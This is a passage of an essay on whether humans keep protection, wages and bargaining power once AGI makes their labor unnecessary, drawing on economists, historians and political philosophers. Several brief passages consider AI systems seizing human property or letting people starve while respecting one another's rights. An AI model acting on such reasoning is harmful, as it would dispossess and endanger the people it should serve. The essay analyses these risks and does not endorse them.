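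Patience cannot sustain cooperation if each trade is worth nothing. Salib and Goldstein accept that legal rights will not keep humans safe once they have nothing to offer, but they think it could be a long time before that happens. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour may pay an accountant $300 to prepare her taxes even if she could do them herself in half an hour, because that half hour is worth $500 to her. An AI short of computing power might likewise pay people to look after its machines. But if it were short of energy, which people also need to live, it would do better to let them starve.

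Even AIs that needed a legal system might not include humans in it. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that several AIs could respect one another's property while taking everything people own. Similarly, nobody concludes that a farmer would steal from other farmers because he takes eggs from his hens. AIs might also be able to check each other's honesty by inspecting each other's minds, which humans could not do. A law that gave people most of the world's property would then be as fragile as a law that gave mice most of the property in a human city.

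This is a strong objection to relying on contracts for protection from AIs far more capable than people. It also describes something human owners of AI might do to everyone else, though the comparison with hens is weaker in that case. A farmer can't become a hen, but a rich person can lose a fortune or fall out with richer people. Owners also can't read each other's minds, so they would have to guess whether a partner who robbed the public would rob them too.

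### Rules that the strong need for each other

Powerful people have often made laws mainly to protect themselves from one another. In 1215 England's barons forced King John to promise in Magna Carta that he would not imprison any free man except by the judgment of his equals or the law of the land. This did little for the many peasants who were not free. Douglass North, John Wallis and Barry Weingast argue that equality before the law grew out of such rules among elites. But that took centuries, and elites needed other people to work and fight for them the whole time.

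Suppose ten companies owned most of the world's AI and robots, and millions of people owned small shares in them. The companies would want courts to settle disputes among themselves. If those courts let them confiscate the small shareholders' property, each company might wonder whether it would be next, which would give it a selfish reason to defend everyone's property. This protection would fail if the companies could agree on a line that none of them expected to fall below. Slaveholders in the American South drew such a line by race, and for generations it did not make their own property less secure. The protection would also fail if one company defeated the other nine.

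Owners who feared their rivals might also court the public, as parties did when they gave more people the vote. But they would have reason to do so only if the public could still help one side win, through votes that officials counted or by some other means.

The strong may also obey the law out of habit, or because they want others to see their power as legitimate. In July 1974 the US Supreme Court ordered President Richard Nixon to hand over recordings of his conversations. He commanded the armed forces, but he agreed to comply the same day and announced his resignation about two weeks later. He complied because he faced impeachment by Congress and could not expect officials to follow him if he defied the court, not because he needed the public's labor.

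Hadfield and Weingast cite psychological evidence from Tom Tyler and others that people are more likely to obey rules that they believe treat them fairly. But most of the people studied could not break the law with impunity, so the evidence applies less to rulers. In *Whigs and Hunters* (1975), the historian E. P. Thompson argued that England's eighteenth-century landowners used the law to serve their own interests, but had to accept some real limits. He reasoned that the law could make their power look just only if they sometimes lost in court.

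A ruler who no longer needed the public might care less about looking just. But rulers also want the respect of their friends and children, and many want to think well of themselves, whether or not they need anyone's labor. These wishes don't reliably prevent mistreatment, though, because people are good at finding reasons why those they mistreat deserve it.

Salib and Goldstein give a more practical reason to expect the law to last. Judges, police and most other officials follow it by default, so anyone who wants to ignore it has to persuade many of them at once. This would slow down even a very powerful company or president. But a government that replaced these officials with machines would keep this protection only if it chose machines that refused unlawful orders.

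## How self-sufficient could AI make a country, a company or a small group?

A government that replaced its officials, soldiers and workers with machines would still need land, electricity and chips to run them, and it might still find some people worth hiring. How well a group could manage without outsiders depends on whether the outsiders' work is still worth paying for and what else those outsiders control.

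A machine that does everything better than people would not necessarily put them out of work. A lawyer might pay an accountant to prepare her taxes even though she could do them faster herself, because her time is worth more in court. Economists call this comparative advantage. An owner of machines likewise gains by hiring people if that frees the machines for more valuable work.

Whether the work pays a living wage depends partly on how scarce machines are. Suppose a person can pack 1 crate a day, while a machine can pack 10 and costs $20 a day. If anyone can get more machines at that price, packing a crate costs $2, so nobody will pay a person more than $2 a day for the job. Now suppose machines are scarce and each could earn $500 a day elsewhere. Using one to pack crates then means giving up $500 a day, or $50 a crate, so a person can earn up to $50 a day for the same work.

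Comparative advantage keeps wages up only while machines are scarce. At $2 a day, the packer might not find a job, because an employer could easily spend more than that on a workbench and checking for mistakes.

Even though the $50 wage is good, it would give a single packer little leverage. The employer could have a machine pack the crate for the same price, and so would lose nothing if the packer quit. A strike by thousands of packers would hurt more, because replacing them all at once would draw scarce machines away from other work and drive up the machines' price.

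### Wages in an economy with AGI

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) worked out what would happen in the long run if computing power kept growing and AI could do every job given enough of it. He calls work a bottleneck if the economy cannot keep growing unless people or machines do more of it, or its price rises without limit. His examples include producing food and energy, moving goods, scientific research, policing and national defense. Other work is supplementary, such as crafts, hospitality, customer support and perhaps judging court cases. People would value it, but the economy could grow without more of it.

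Machines would eventually do at least some of every kind of bottleneck work. Suppose people did all the repairs to power lines while machines did everything else. As the machines multiplied, a fixed number of repairs would hold back more and more production, until it became profitable to use some machines for repairs. People could keep working beside the machines, and might be the only ones doing some supplementary work. But nobody would pay them more than the cost of the computing power that could replace them.

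Today people and machines multiply each other's output, and a truck without a driver delivers nothing. Once machines could do all the bottleneck work, the two would simply add up. Leaving aside work that only people do, Restrepo's result is

output = A × (Q + L)

where Q is the economy's computing power, L is the computing power it would take to replace everyone's work, and A is what one unit of computing power produces. If A is 1 and L is 100, the economy develops like this:

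| Computing power (Q) | Output | Total wages | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| 900 | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| 9,900 | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |

Wages stay constant while the labor share falls toward zero. If everyone went on strike, output would fall by 100, the amount the strikers had been earning. The owners of the machines would be no worse off, even in the first row, where people still earn half of all income. In this model, workers lose their leverage as soon as machines can do the bottleneck work, long before the labor share nears zero.

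That could still take a while. Restrepo cites estimates that the world's computers could do about 10²¹ operations a second in 2023, and that a human brain does between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸. Even at the low estimate, eight billion brains did 80,000 times as many operations a second as the computers could. But computing power has grown quickly since then, and a machine may need far less of it than a brain does for the same job.

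Restrepo also argues that workers as a group could not end up earning less than before AGI. If they did, some could move to a zone without AI, work as they used to and earn their old wages. This argument holds only if nothing is scarce except computing power and human skill. People in the zone would also need land, and the owners of AI might outbid them for it. Suppose a farmer grows food worth $40 a day on land that rents for $10. If a company would pay $100 a day to put a data center there, the farmer could not afford to stay.

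Restrepo acknowledges the problem but expects AI to increase the supply of land and energy too. He adds that people own land and energy as well as their labor, so their combined income would still rise. That does little for people who own no land. A farmer who owned the plot would get $100 a day without working, but a tenant would have to leave, as Highland tenants did when sheep farmers offered more rent.

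Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh reached a gloomier conclusion about wages in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). They treat work as a collection of tasks, with machines taking over the simpler ones first. Automation lowers wages by crowding people into the tasks that remain, while investment in more machines raises wages because production still requires human work. Wages may rise forever if human tasks can become more complex without limit. Otherwise, they collapse once machines can do even the most complex tasks, and they may start falling earlier if automation outpaces investment. A shortage of something that can't be produced, such as land, could deepen the fall.

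The two models disagree partly because they assume different starting points. Restrepo compares AGI with an economy in which people work without any computing power, so machines can only add to what they earn. Korinek and Suh start more realistically, with workers who already use a lot of machinery and who lose out when its owners no longer need anyone to run it.

In both models, some workers can do very well just before AI becomes able to do their work. In Restrepo's, people who do the last essential tasks that AI has not mastered earn a premium because they are irreplaceable, and lose it suddenly when AI can do those tasks too.

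US workers already receive a smaller share of output than they used to. Their share was 63.9 percent in early 2000, according to Popular Information's *A new low for American workers*. By the second quarter of 2026 it was 52.8 percent, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. The Bureau's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) reports that the share in the third quarter was 1.6 percent lower than a year earlier. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) instead measures workers' share of national income, and reports that 2026 may become the only year since 1929 in which they receive less than half.

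AI probably explains little of the fall in workers' share of income so far. Much of the fall came before AI could do many jobs, and GDN Online attributes the long decline to weaker unions and factories moving abroad, with AI only a possible recent cause. Some economists think changes in accounting created much of the apparent decline. The figures are also a poor measure of workers' leverage today, because most production would stop if workers left, whatever share of the income they get.

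### Work that people want a human to do

In June 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked two economists what would stay scarce after AGI. One of them, Alex Imas of Google DeepMind, proposed the "relational sector", meaning goods and services that people value partly because a human is involved. For example, a machine might diagnose an illness and handle the insurance, while patients pay extra for a doctor to give them the news and support them.

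Imas described an experiment in which people bid real money for an art print. When there was only one copy, they bid much more if a person had made it than if AI had. When there were 500 copies, they bid much less for the human artist's print, but about the same for the AI print. Imas thinks buyers wanted a connection with the artist. If so, the extra value may be hard to keep in anything that people produce in large numbers.

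The other economist, Phil Trammell of the research group Epoch, expects this sector to get a negligible share of spending, though he thinks it could go either way. He imagined someone in medieval Mongolia predicting that people would eventually have all the horses, yogurt and yurts they wanted and spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people found new things to buy, and singers still get a tiny share of spending. Trammell expects machines to keep inventing new things to buy.

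Patel pointed out that money would also flow out of the human part of the economy, because workers such as baristas would buy machine-made goods without machines buying anything from them. Suppose the owners of machines spend $100 on human services, and everyone who earns money this way spends 40 percent of it on other people's services. The first $100 leads to another $40, then $16 and so on, totaling about $167. If the owners stopped spending, all of this income would disappear, and people could live only on their own property or government payments.

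This kind of work also gives workers less leverage than growing food or guarding a palace. A customer who insists on a human barista can usually find another one, and can live without coffee. People who want human company can still mistreat those who provide it, as the long history of domestic slavery shows.

### Needing things instead of workers

A group could stop needing workers and still need other groups. Robots are not yet good enough to replace workers. They have learned everyday hand skills, but only after people showed them what to do hundreds of times.

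A factory can use a robot that fails one time in 25 if somebody is there to pick up what it drops. A group with no human workers would need much more reliable robots. If a repair takes 20 steps and the robot gets each one right 96 percent of the time, it finishes without a mistake only 44 percent of the time. Robots that detected their mistakes and tried again would do better, but some mistakes break the thing being repaired.

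Even heavily automated industries depend on people further up the supply chain. Trammell said in the interview with Patel that owners of capital get only about half the value of American computers and electronics, counting everything that went into them. Most of the rest goes to workers, including those who built the factory's machines. He thinks no supply chain is fully automated yet, but expects some to be in time.

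Suppose robots do eventually take over all this work. The group will still need several things that labor alone cannot provide.

**Land and energy.** Machines can't make much more land, and data centers and solar farms take up land that could be used for homes and farming. Energy is easier to get without outside help. A large country can generate its own electricity from sunlight or nuclear fuel, and solar panels run for decades without fuel.

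**Mineral deposits** exist only in some places, and a few countries dominate the refining of some minerals. China refines most of the world's rare earth metals, which go into the strong magnets used in electric motors, including those in robots. After China restricted exports in 2025, Ford had to close a Chicago car plant for a week. A group could recycle old magnets or design motors without rare earths, but either would take time.

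**Chip factories.** No country can currently make the best AI chips on its own. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the finest patterns on chips. Taiwan makes the majority of the most advanced chips, and South Korean companies make much of the memory used with them.

A group can stockpile spare parts, so losing a supplier harms it only gradually. If a fifth of its working chips failed each year and it could not replace them, it would still have about half of them after three years. A chip maker's refusal to sell may therefore take years to matter, while a walkout by electricians at a power station has an immediate effect.

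Self-sufficiency is expensive for a small group because it spreads the cost of a factory over fewer goods. A $20 billion factory that produces 100 million chips adds $200 to the cost of each one. If a small group built the same factory and made only the 100,000 chips it needed, the factory would add $200,000 to each. AGI could lower this figure, since much of the cost of a factory is the work of designing and building it. If AGI cut the cost of the factory to $200 million, it would add $2,000 to each chip, which a rich group might accept.

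A group can need these things without needing the people who control them. If it wants its neighbors' copper, it can buy the mine or seize it. A chip factory is less worth seizing, because it is useless without engineers who know how to run it and suppliers who send it parts. The need for these people helps protect the country that has the factory from invasion. If AI could run the factory and make the parts, an invader would have more to gain, although the defenders could still blow up the factory.

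Even a country as large as China is far from making everything it needs. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and Chinese AI companies have gotten around this partly by renting Nvidia chips in data centers abroad. Losing that access would slow them down, because Chinese factories cannot yet make equally good chips in large numbers.

These companies would probably fall further behind their American rivals, but they would not have to stop. A country that only wanted AI good enough to run its farms and police its streets could manage with fewer and older chips. Chinese AI companies depend on a few foreign suppliers and the governments that control those suppliers' exports, and much less on foreign workers in general. Export restrictions give China a strong reason to build its own chip industry, so governments that use this leverage may lose it sooner.

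### A country, a company and a household

The size of the group makes a large difference to what it could do for itself if robots could do most physical work.

| Group | Could supply for itself | Would still need from outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Large country | Food, energy, most manufactured goods, its own defense | Some minerals, and the best chips until it can make them |
| AI company | Software, machine labor, power from plants it buys | Chips, customers, and a government to protect its property |
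| Household or small club | Food, housing and services from robots it already owns | Chips, medicines, spare parts, and protection from stronger groups |

A large country comes closest to self-sufficiency because it has land, an army and enough demand to keep big factories busy. A small country might replace all its workers with AI long before it could make its own chips.

*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes how AI companies might close some of the gap by buying land, power suppliers and chip makers. Government support would help them borrow cheaply. They could also charge their customers more. Once a business had dismissed its staff and reorganized around AI, its supplier could raise the price and take most of the savings. Carvalho notes that this would be much harder if AI became cheap enough for anyone to run.

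A company that buys a power plant still depends on the people who run it and the state that licenses it. Carvalho expects the leading companies to merge with the security services, since governments will want to protect the companies' AI systems from theft. Such a company could become very powerful without becoming self-sufficient.

Companies gain nothing by giving the public money to buy their products, though people sometimes argue that companies will want the public to have money because they will always need customers. Suppose the companies' owners pay $100 in tax, the government gives it to the public, and the public spends it on goods that cost the companies $60 to make. The owners get their $100 back but are $60 worse off because they paid to make the goods. Carvalho reasons that ordinary people would matter as consumers only until their savings ran out. A single company might still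 support such payments if its rivals paid most of the tax.

In Carvalho's most extreme scenario, individual families become almost self-sufficient. Today, a family that owns a car factory sells the cars and spends the profit on food, clothes, cooks and gardeners. With advanced robots, it could convert the factory to make household robots that would grow its food and cotton, build its houses and teach its children. The family would then buy and sell almost nothing, so taxes on profits, wages and sales would raise very little from it.

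Medieval lords could not withdraw like this, because they needed a steward to run the estate, a clerk to keep the accounts, a butcher and a blacksmith. Custom gave these people claims on the lord in return. Carvalho fears that families living in automated palaces would lose the everyday contact that creates sympathy with other people, and would stop supporting schools, hospitals and pensions. In the worst case, he imagines the families eventually eliminating everyone else. He presents all this as unlikely but catastrophic.

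The biggest obstacle is that a car factory cannot make chips or medicines. The family's robots would need new parts within a few years, and the family could not afford a separate factory for each part. It would also give up a fortune by leaving the market, because a factory that can make a hundred thousand robots a year is worth far more to an owner who sells them than to one who keeps a few dozen. Comparative advantage also gives rich people a reason to trade, even when they could make everything themselves.

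Palaces also need defending. If the state's army protects them, the state can demand payment, and it can tax land and buildings even if nobody sells anything. If each family has its own robot army, it has to worry about families with bigger ones. Many rich people would also miss having visitors to impress.

Carvalho also mentions a version in which rich families form a club and trade critical resources only with one another. This is more plausible, because one member could own mines, another chip factories and another power plants. Together they might own a whole supply chain without giving up economies of scale. They would still depend on each other, but not on the public. They would first have to own a large part of the world economy, though, which makes this closer to Carvalho's scenario of AI companies that absorb everything than to a rich household with its own robots.

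If the club did leave everyone else alone, the others could keep working for one another as people do now. They would be in Restrepo's zone without AI. They would suffer if they had forgotten how to do the work, or if the club had taken the best land and the power supply.

Carvalho thinks people might forget their skills. A student who sees AI write better programs than most professionals has less reason to learn programming, and then has less to teach the next student. He compares this to the decline of literacy in Europe after the fall of the western Roman Empire. The comparison is speculative, since people who kept their books and some ordinary AI tutors could relearn most skills. But relearning takes years, and they would still need a supply of food during that time.

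### Which needs would go first

Employers will probably stop needing many office workers first, because software is easy to copy and its mistakes are often cheap to correct. Even that may be slow. Imas told Patel that American phone companies took about twenty years to replace their operators with equipment that already existed. At about the time employers can do without those office workers, governments can do without informants and clerks, but they still need police officers to make arrests.

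Robots would replace factory and warehouse workers next, since they work best where everything is in its expected place. They would replace plumbers, builders, nurses and infantry later, because those jobs are done in places that change all the time. The people who make and repair the robots would be among the last to be replaced, and could be very well paid until then.

Chip makers and mineral suppliers may keep their leverage longer still, because a rival needs years to build a factory or open a mine. A group would always need land, energy and a way to deter other armed groups, however much it could produce for itself.

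Most people would lose their leverage early in this sequence. Hundreds of millions of people do office and factory work, while a few companies and governments control advanced chips and rare metals. A government could therefore stop needing most of its own citizens while it still had to negotiate with foreign suppliers.

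## Could groups with different values live apart in peace?

If machines let groups produce what they want without outsiders' work, people who disagree about how to live could separate. A strict religious community and a secular one would not have to argue over what schools teach, because each could run its own. Noosphere89 considered this dangerous because people who can found their own society have less reason to tolerate anyone else's values. But some political philosophers have described a similar arrangement as an ideal.

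In the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick argued that people differ too much for any single community to be best for everybody. He proposed a framework in which anyone could found a community, join one that would accept them, or leave. A community could be as strict as its members liked, as long as it did not force its way of life on outsiders.

Chandran Kukathas's *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003) pictures the groups in a society as islands in a sea of mutual toleration. Kukathas argues that outsiders should not interfere with a group, even if it raises its children in ways they think harmful, as long as its members are free to leave. He distrusts any state strong enough to correct the groups' mistakes, because it could also force its own mistakes on all of them.

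AI could remove a practical obstacle to living apart. Today, 500 people who want to live by unusual rules can't run a hospital or maintain a power grid, so they have to rely on outsiders and make concessions to them. Robots and AI doctors might do most of this work, although the community would still have to buy chips and medicines.

The freedom to leave does little for someone who has nowhere to go. The philosopher Susan Moller Okin objected that girls who have little schooling and marry young may have no real chance of leaving. AGI could make leaving even harder. In Nozick's idealized version, communities compete for members because each member brings something the others want. A person who owned nothing and whose work had no value could offer only her company, so fewer communities might take her in.

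### What could break the peace

People who disagree usually live side by side, so some would first have to move. When Britain divided India in 1947, about 15 million people fled across the new borders and hundreds of thousands died, perhaps more than a million. India and Pakistan have since fought several wars, mostly over Kashmir. AI might make moving cheaper, but it would not settle who keeps the land both sides want.

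Even communities that start far apart may run out of room. If one of them doubled its robots every five years, along with the land and energy they used, it would need about a thousand times as much land and energy after fifty years. Neighbors that wanted to stay small would need some way to stop it.

Groups that want nothing from each other can also fight out of fear. Whatever one side does to protect itself may look to the other like preparation for an attack, a problem political scientists call the security dilemma. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the danger is greatest when attack is easier than defense and nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones.

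Suppose a community values its way of life at 100 and has no use for its neighbor's land. Winning a war would reduce that value to 80, losing would reduce it to 0, and whoever strikes first wins nine times out of ten. Striking first is then worth 0.9 × 80 = 72 on average, while being attacked is worth 0.1 × 80 = 8. The community would prefer peace, which is worth 100, but if it thinks the neighbor is more than about 30 percent likely to attack, it does better by attacking first.

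If weapons favored the defender, so that whoever struck first won only one time in five, striking first would be worth 16 to the community and being attacked would be worth 64. The community would then gain nothing by starting a war, however little it trusted its neighbor. Nobody knows whether AI will favor attackers or defenders. For example, it can find software flaws both for attackers and for the people who repair them.

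Some harm crosses borders without anyone intending it. Suppose each of 1,000 communities has a 0.1 percent chance per year of accidentally releasing an engineered disease. The chance of at least one release in a given year is about 63 percent. Every community would therefore have good reason to care how the others run their laboratories.

People may also object to what others do among themselves. In 1846 the Mormons began to leave Illinois, where a mob had killed the founder of their church, for the valley of the Great Salt Lake, more than a thousand miles away. Their leader, Brigham Young, wanted them to produce nearly everything they needed. But many Americans were outraged that Mormon men could have several wives. In 1857 President James Buchanan sent an army to Utah, partly because he believed its leaders were defying federal authority. In 1887 Congress dissolved the church as a corporation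 and ordered much of its property seized. In 1890 the church told its members to give up polygamy.

The Mormons separated about as completely as anyone could at the time, but they still needed other people's tolerance. Self-sufficiency lets groups live apart, but a stronger group can still interfere from a distance, and it has less to lose by attacking people it doesn't trade with. Interference can sometimes be justified. If an island mistreated children who could not leave, many people would think outsiders ought to help them.

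### A rule against harming others

L Rudolf L told Noosphere89 that peace depended on both the balance of attack and defense and whether developers could build AI that reliably kept its users from harming anyone else. If they could, everyone could safely have an AGI and use it to build whatever society they liked, but not to attack other people's.

Somebody would have to put this rule into every AI and stop people from building AIs without it. L Rudolf L admitted that the result might be a single world power that let people do as they liked in their own playgrounds. If that power became corrupt or stopped adapting, nobody would be left to correct it. The world might also lose the benefit of many independent societies trying different things and copying what works.

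Nozick's framework has the same difficulty, because it needs a central authority to stop communities from invading one another and to protect people who want to leave. An authority strong enough to enforce this on communities armed with AGI could also rule them. The post *By strong default ASI will end liberal democracy* argues that whoever controls a superintelligent AI could defeat any opposition, even if a democracy built it. Defeating all opposition would require a lead nobody else could close, and Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers it possible that competitors would soon catch up.

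Several groups could instead inspect one another's AI and act together against anyone who removed the rule. This would avoid a single ruler, but the groups would have to agree on what counts as harm. They could easily agree that an invasion does, but they might disagree about whether a community harms its children by teaching them nothing about the outside world. Each group would also have reason to choose a definition that allowed its own customs.

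### Does losing trade lead to war?

Countries already live apart under different laws, so their history can show whether groups are more likely to fight when they need less from each other. *Make Trade Not War?* (Martin, Mayer and Thoenig, 2008) starts from the idea that wars happen when negotiations fail. Both governments know that war would hurt them, but each knows more than the other about its own strength and exaggerates it to get better terms. Sometimes both exaggerate so much that they can't agree. The more they would lose in a war, the more agreements both would prefer to fighting.

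A country would lose more in a war with its neighbor if it replaced some of the goods it makes with imports from that neighbor, and less if it replaced them with imports from elsewhere. Suppose it makes 80 of every 100 goods it consumes, and buys 10 from the neighbor and 10 from elsewhere. If it would lose a tenth of its own goods and half of the neighbor's in a war, it would lose 8 + 5 = 13. If it made only 70 and bought 20 from the neighbor, it would lose 7 + 10 = 17. If it made 50 and bought 10 from the neighbor and 40 from elsewhere, it would lose 5 + 5 = 10.

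Martin and colleagues tested this on conflicts between 1950 and 2000, including shows of force such as moving troops to a border. They estimated the risk of conflict in 2000 for countries less than 1,000 kilometers apart, and what the risk would have been if trade had stayed at its 1970 level.

| Trade with each other | Trade with everyone else | Risk of conflict in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 level | 2000 level | 4.46% |
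| 1970 level | 2000 level | 4.81% |
| 2000 level | 1970 level | 3.41% |
| 1970 level | 1970 level | 3.67% |

Three decades of growing trade had therefore made conflict between neighbors about a fifth more likely. The effect was much smaller for countries farther apart. Trade and peace may both result from friendly relations, so Martin and colleagues also compared each pair of countries with itself over time. They then used changes in trade that had little to do with the pair's own relations, such as those caused by European tariff cuts for poor countries. In nearly all of these tests, trade with other countries still raised the risk of conflict between the pair, but it was less certain that trade between the two lowered it.

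Jong-Wha Lee and Ju Hyun Pyun studied the same half century and found almost the reverse, that both kinds of trade promote peace, according to a Cato Institute brief on their work. They suggest that countries with many trading partners avoid war because it could disrupt their trade with all of them.

The best evidence on how trade between two countries affects conflict comes from *The “Peace Dividend” of International Trade* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026). It uses the spread of air freight, which helped some pairs of countries much more than others. For example, the route from Lithuania to Iraq is about 14,000 kilometers by sea but under 3,000 by direct flight, while the sea route between Germany and Norway was already short. CSIS's *How Trade Reduces the Risk of War*, which one of the researchers co-wrote, reports that doubling two countries' trade cut their risk of conflict by roughly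 30 percent.

Politics did not determine which countries had long sea routes, so this is stronger evidence than comparing friendly and hostile countries. But aircraft also carry tourists, students and diplomats, who might reduce conflict independently of trade in goods.

These findings are harder to apply to self-sufficient groups, which would give up both kinds of trade. Martin and colleagues estimate that neighbors were safer when both kinds were low. But AI would also replace the neighbor's goods, as an extra foreign supplier does, so a group would lose less by going to war. The AI's factories would be at home, though, where the enemy could bomb them, while a foreign supplier's are abroad.

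Trade may also be a small part of what makes war costly. Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig (2025), in *The Fragmentation Paradox*, estimated that a war with China would have cost the United States up to 14.4 percent of its consumption. Only about 1.3 points of this came from trade ties, and most of the rest came from the damage they assumed a war would do. They then simulated a 25 percent rise in the cost of bringing Chinese goods to America, which cut those imports by about two-thirds. The chance of settling a dispute peacefully, which they had set at 100 percent, fell to about 97 percent. That is a modest drop for such a large loss of trade, though an extra 3 percent risk of war between nuclear powers would be alarming.

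Trade did not keep the peace in 1914, when Britain and Germany went to war despite being among each other's best customers. Norman Angell had argued in *The Great Illusion* (1910) that conquest was no longer profitable because modern wealth depended on credit and commerce. The war did ruin the winners as well as the losers, as he expected, but that did not prevent it. It is also evidence against the claim by Martin and colleagues, which they could not test, that open trade makes world wars less likely. The Second World War fits their claim better because it broke out after world trade had collapsed, but two cases are too few to settle the question.

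Dependence can cause a war when one side fears losing its supplies. Japan got most of its oil from the United States until Washington cut it off in the summer of 1941. In December Japan attacked Pearl Harbor and set out to seize the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies. A Japan that could make its own fuel would have had less reason to do this.

### When land is worth more than people

Angell's argument against conquest would be much weaker after AGI. At present, most of a rich country's income comes from its people's work, which a conqueror can't easily seize. The United States could probably defeat Mexico, but buying what Mexicans make is cheaper. After a conquest, it would have to control a hostile population that produced less than before, and it would lose one of its main trading partners.

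After AGI, Mexico's income would come mainly from its land, minerals and machines, which an invader could take. The invader could replace the population with copies of its own AI and lose very little production. It could also keep the gains from trade, because the AI copies could supply whatever the old inhabitants had supplied.

Suppose a country produces 100 a year, of which 70 comes from people's work and 30 from property. An occupier could take a tenth of the income from work and four-fifths of the income from property, and would spend 40 a year on the occupation. It would collect 7 + 24 = 31 and lose 9. If AGI changed the split to 5 from work and 95 from property, the occupier would collect 0.5 + 76 = 76.5 and gain 36.5.

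Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990 resembles the second case, because Kuwait's wealth was in its oil and much of the population fled. Martin and colleagues also found that oil exporters were in conflicts more often than other countries. But a coalition of other states drove Iraq out within seven months, so a country whose wealth makes it a target can still have protectors.

The contrast with the present is also less sharp than it looks. In *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996), the political scientist Peter Liberman showed that Nazi Germany extracted a great deal from the industrial economies of occupied western Europe, where most people kept working. The difficulty of exploiting conquered workers may therefore protect countries less than people suppose. After AGI, defenders could still destroy their machines and power plants before an invader captured them, or threaten to use nuclear weapons.

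*AGI and the structural foundations of democracy and the rule-based international order*, a January 2026 post, argues that workers have a say in government because the economy needs them, and that strong countries likewise follow common rules because they gain from trading with weaker ones. If one country's AI made nearly everything better and more cheaply, that country would gain less from trade with weaker ones and have less reason to keep the rules. Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* also warns that countries without advanced AI of their own could become permanently irrelevant.

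The parallel between a country that loses its trade and a citizen who loses a job is useful but incomplete, because the country usually still has an army to protect it and the citizen does not. A mid-sized country with good defenses might therefore stay independent even if its exports became worthless. Its citizens could be in more danger than the country itself if the government had replaced their work and controlled the weapons.

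### What rivals can gain by compromise

Groups that have stopped trading can still gain by making a deal instead of fighting. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) imagines two movements competing to control the future. Deep ecologists want to preserve nature as it is, including the suffering of wild animals. Animal welfarists want to end that suffering, even if most wild habitats disappear. Each side values complete victory at 100 and defeat at 0, and each has an even chance of winning, so each expects 50 from a fight.

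The ecologists and welfarists can do better because they care most about different things. The ecologists may care mainly about the variety of species and about large, majestic animals, while most of the animals the welfarists worry about are small and numerous. If the two sides agree to remove 60 percent of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists would miss least, each side might get a guaranteed 60.

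The terms of such a deal depend on who would win the fight. In Tomasik's example, a side that wins completely gets 40 points more than it would from an even compromise, and the other side gets 60 fewer. If that ratio is constant, each point the stronger side gives up is worth 1.5 points to the weaker side.

| Chances of winning | Expected from fighting | A compromise both prefer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 50 and 50 | 60 and 60 |
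| 90% and 10% | 90 and 10 | 92 and 12 |
| 100% and 0% | 100 and 0 | None |

Nobody in this example works for anybody else, so the gains from compromise would remain after AGI. But they depend on each side being able to win or at least do some damage. If the stronger side were certain to win but would lose 5 in the fighting, it would expect 95, so it would do better to compromise, keeping 96 and leaving the weaker side with 6. A group that could neither win nor do any damage would get nothing, unless the other side cared about it. Tomasik accepts that compromises depend on power, not fairness.

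Utah's settlement with the federal government was a lopsided compromise of this sort. The Mormons gave up polygamy but kept their faith and most of their influence in Utah, which became a state in 1896.

Tomasik also considers why rivals often fail to reach a deal. They may disagree about who would win, or bluff. Some hold an issue sacred and become angrier when offered money, though they may give way in return for a concession on something else they hold sacred. Others would rather gamble. If a group valued half the world's resources only a quarter as much as all of them, it would prefer an even chance of getting everything to a guaranteed half.

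Rapid changes in power make deals harder to keep. Suppose one side is ahead in AI and has a 90 percent chance of winning a war now, but expects its rival to catch up within a year. If winning is worth 100, attacking today is worth 90 to the leader, while the compromise they would make as equals is worth only 60. The rival could promise it 92 in return for peace, but would have no reason to keep the promise after catching up. A reader commenting on the post *Issues with uneven AI resource distribution* argues that a country with a large but temporary lead should attack, because its rivals' values might otherwise control the future.

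This argument is too hasty, because a nuclear-armed rival could make even a successful attack ruinous, and a war would waste much of what the two sides were fighting over. But it still suggests that a slow and even spread of AI would be safer than a race in which one side briefly has a large lead.

Tomasik proposes that groups divide up territory, including in space, before anyone expands into it. They could agree to a division more easily while none of them knew who would end up strongest. They would still need to be able to defend their shares, because a group that later grew much stronger than the others might want to divide everything again.

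## Why are people protected today when nobody needs their labor?

Hundreds of millions of people already live mostly on what others provide. Retired people could not win a fight with the governments that pay their pensions, and few employers would miss their work. Yet rich countries spend about 8 percent of national output on public pensions and support disabled people who have never been able to earn a living. This is encouraging evidence that people can be safe without being needed, as long as the reasons for supporting them don't depend on other people's work.

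### Why workers support people who do not work

Old people vote in large numbers. About three-quarters of Americans over 65 voted in the 2024 presidential election, compared with about half of those under 25. When the Reagan administration proposed cutting benefits for early retirees in 1981, the Senate voted 96 to 0 against it.

Votes do not seem to be the main reason for pensions, since democracies have spent no more on them than dictatorships have. *Do Democracies Have Different Public Policies than Nondemocracies?* (Mulligan, Gil and Sala-i-Martin, 2004) found this by comparing 142 countries between 1960 and 1990, after allowing for differences such as income and the number of old people. *Social Security and Democracy*, by Mulligan and colleagues, found that democracies spent slightly less, if anything. It also includes case studies from South America and southern Europe, where countries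 with very different political histories ended up with the same pension policies.

Dictatorships were, however, more likely than democracies to torture and execute people, censor the press and restrict religion. Voting may therefore do more for tolerance and for limits on rulers than for pensions.

These comparisons measure total spending, not who receives it, and a dictator may spend the money on retired officers. Votes may therefore still help people who need support. The economist Grant Miller found that child deaths fell by 8 to 15 percent when American states gave women the vote, as politicians began to spend more on public health. But a country can start paying pensions without pressure from pensioners' votes. Most recipients of Britain's first state pensions in 1909 were women, who could not vote for Parliament.

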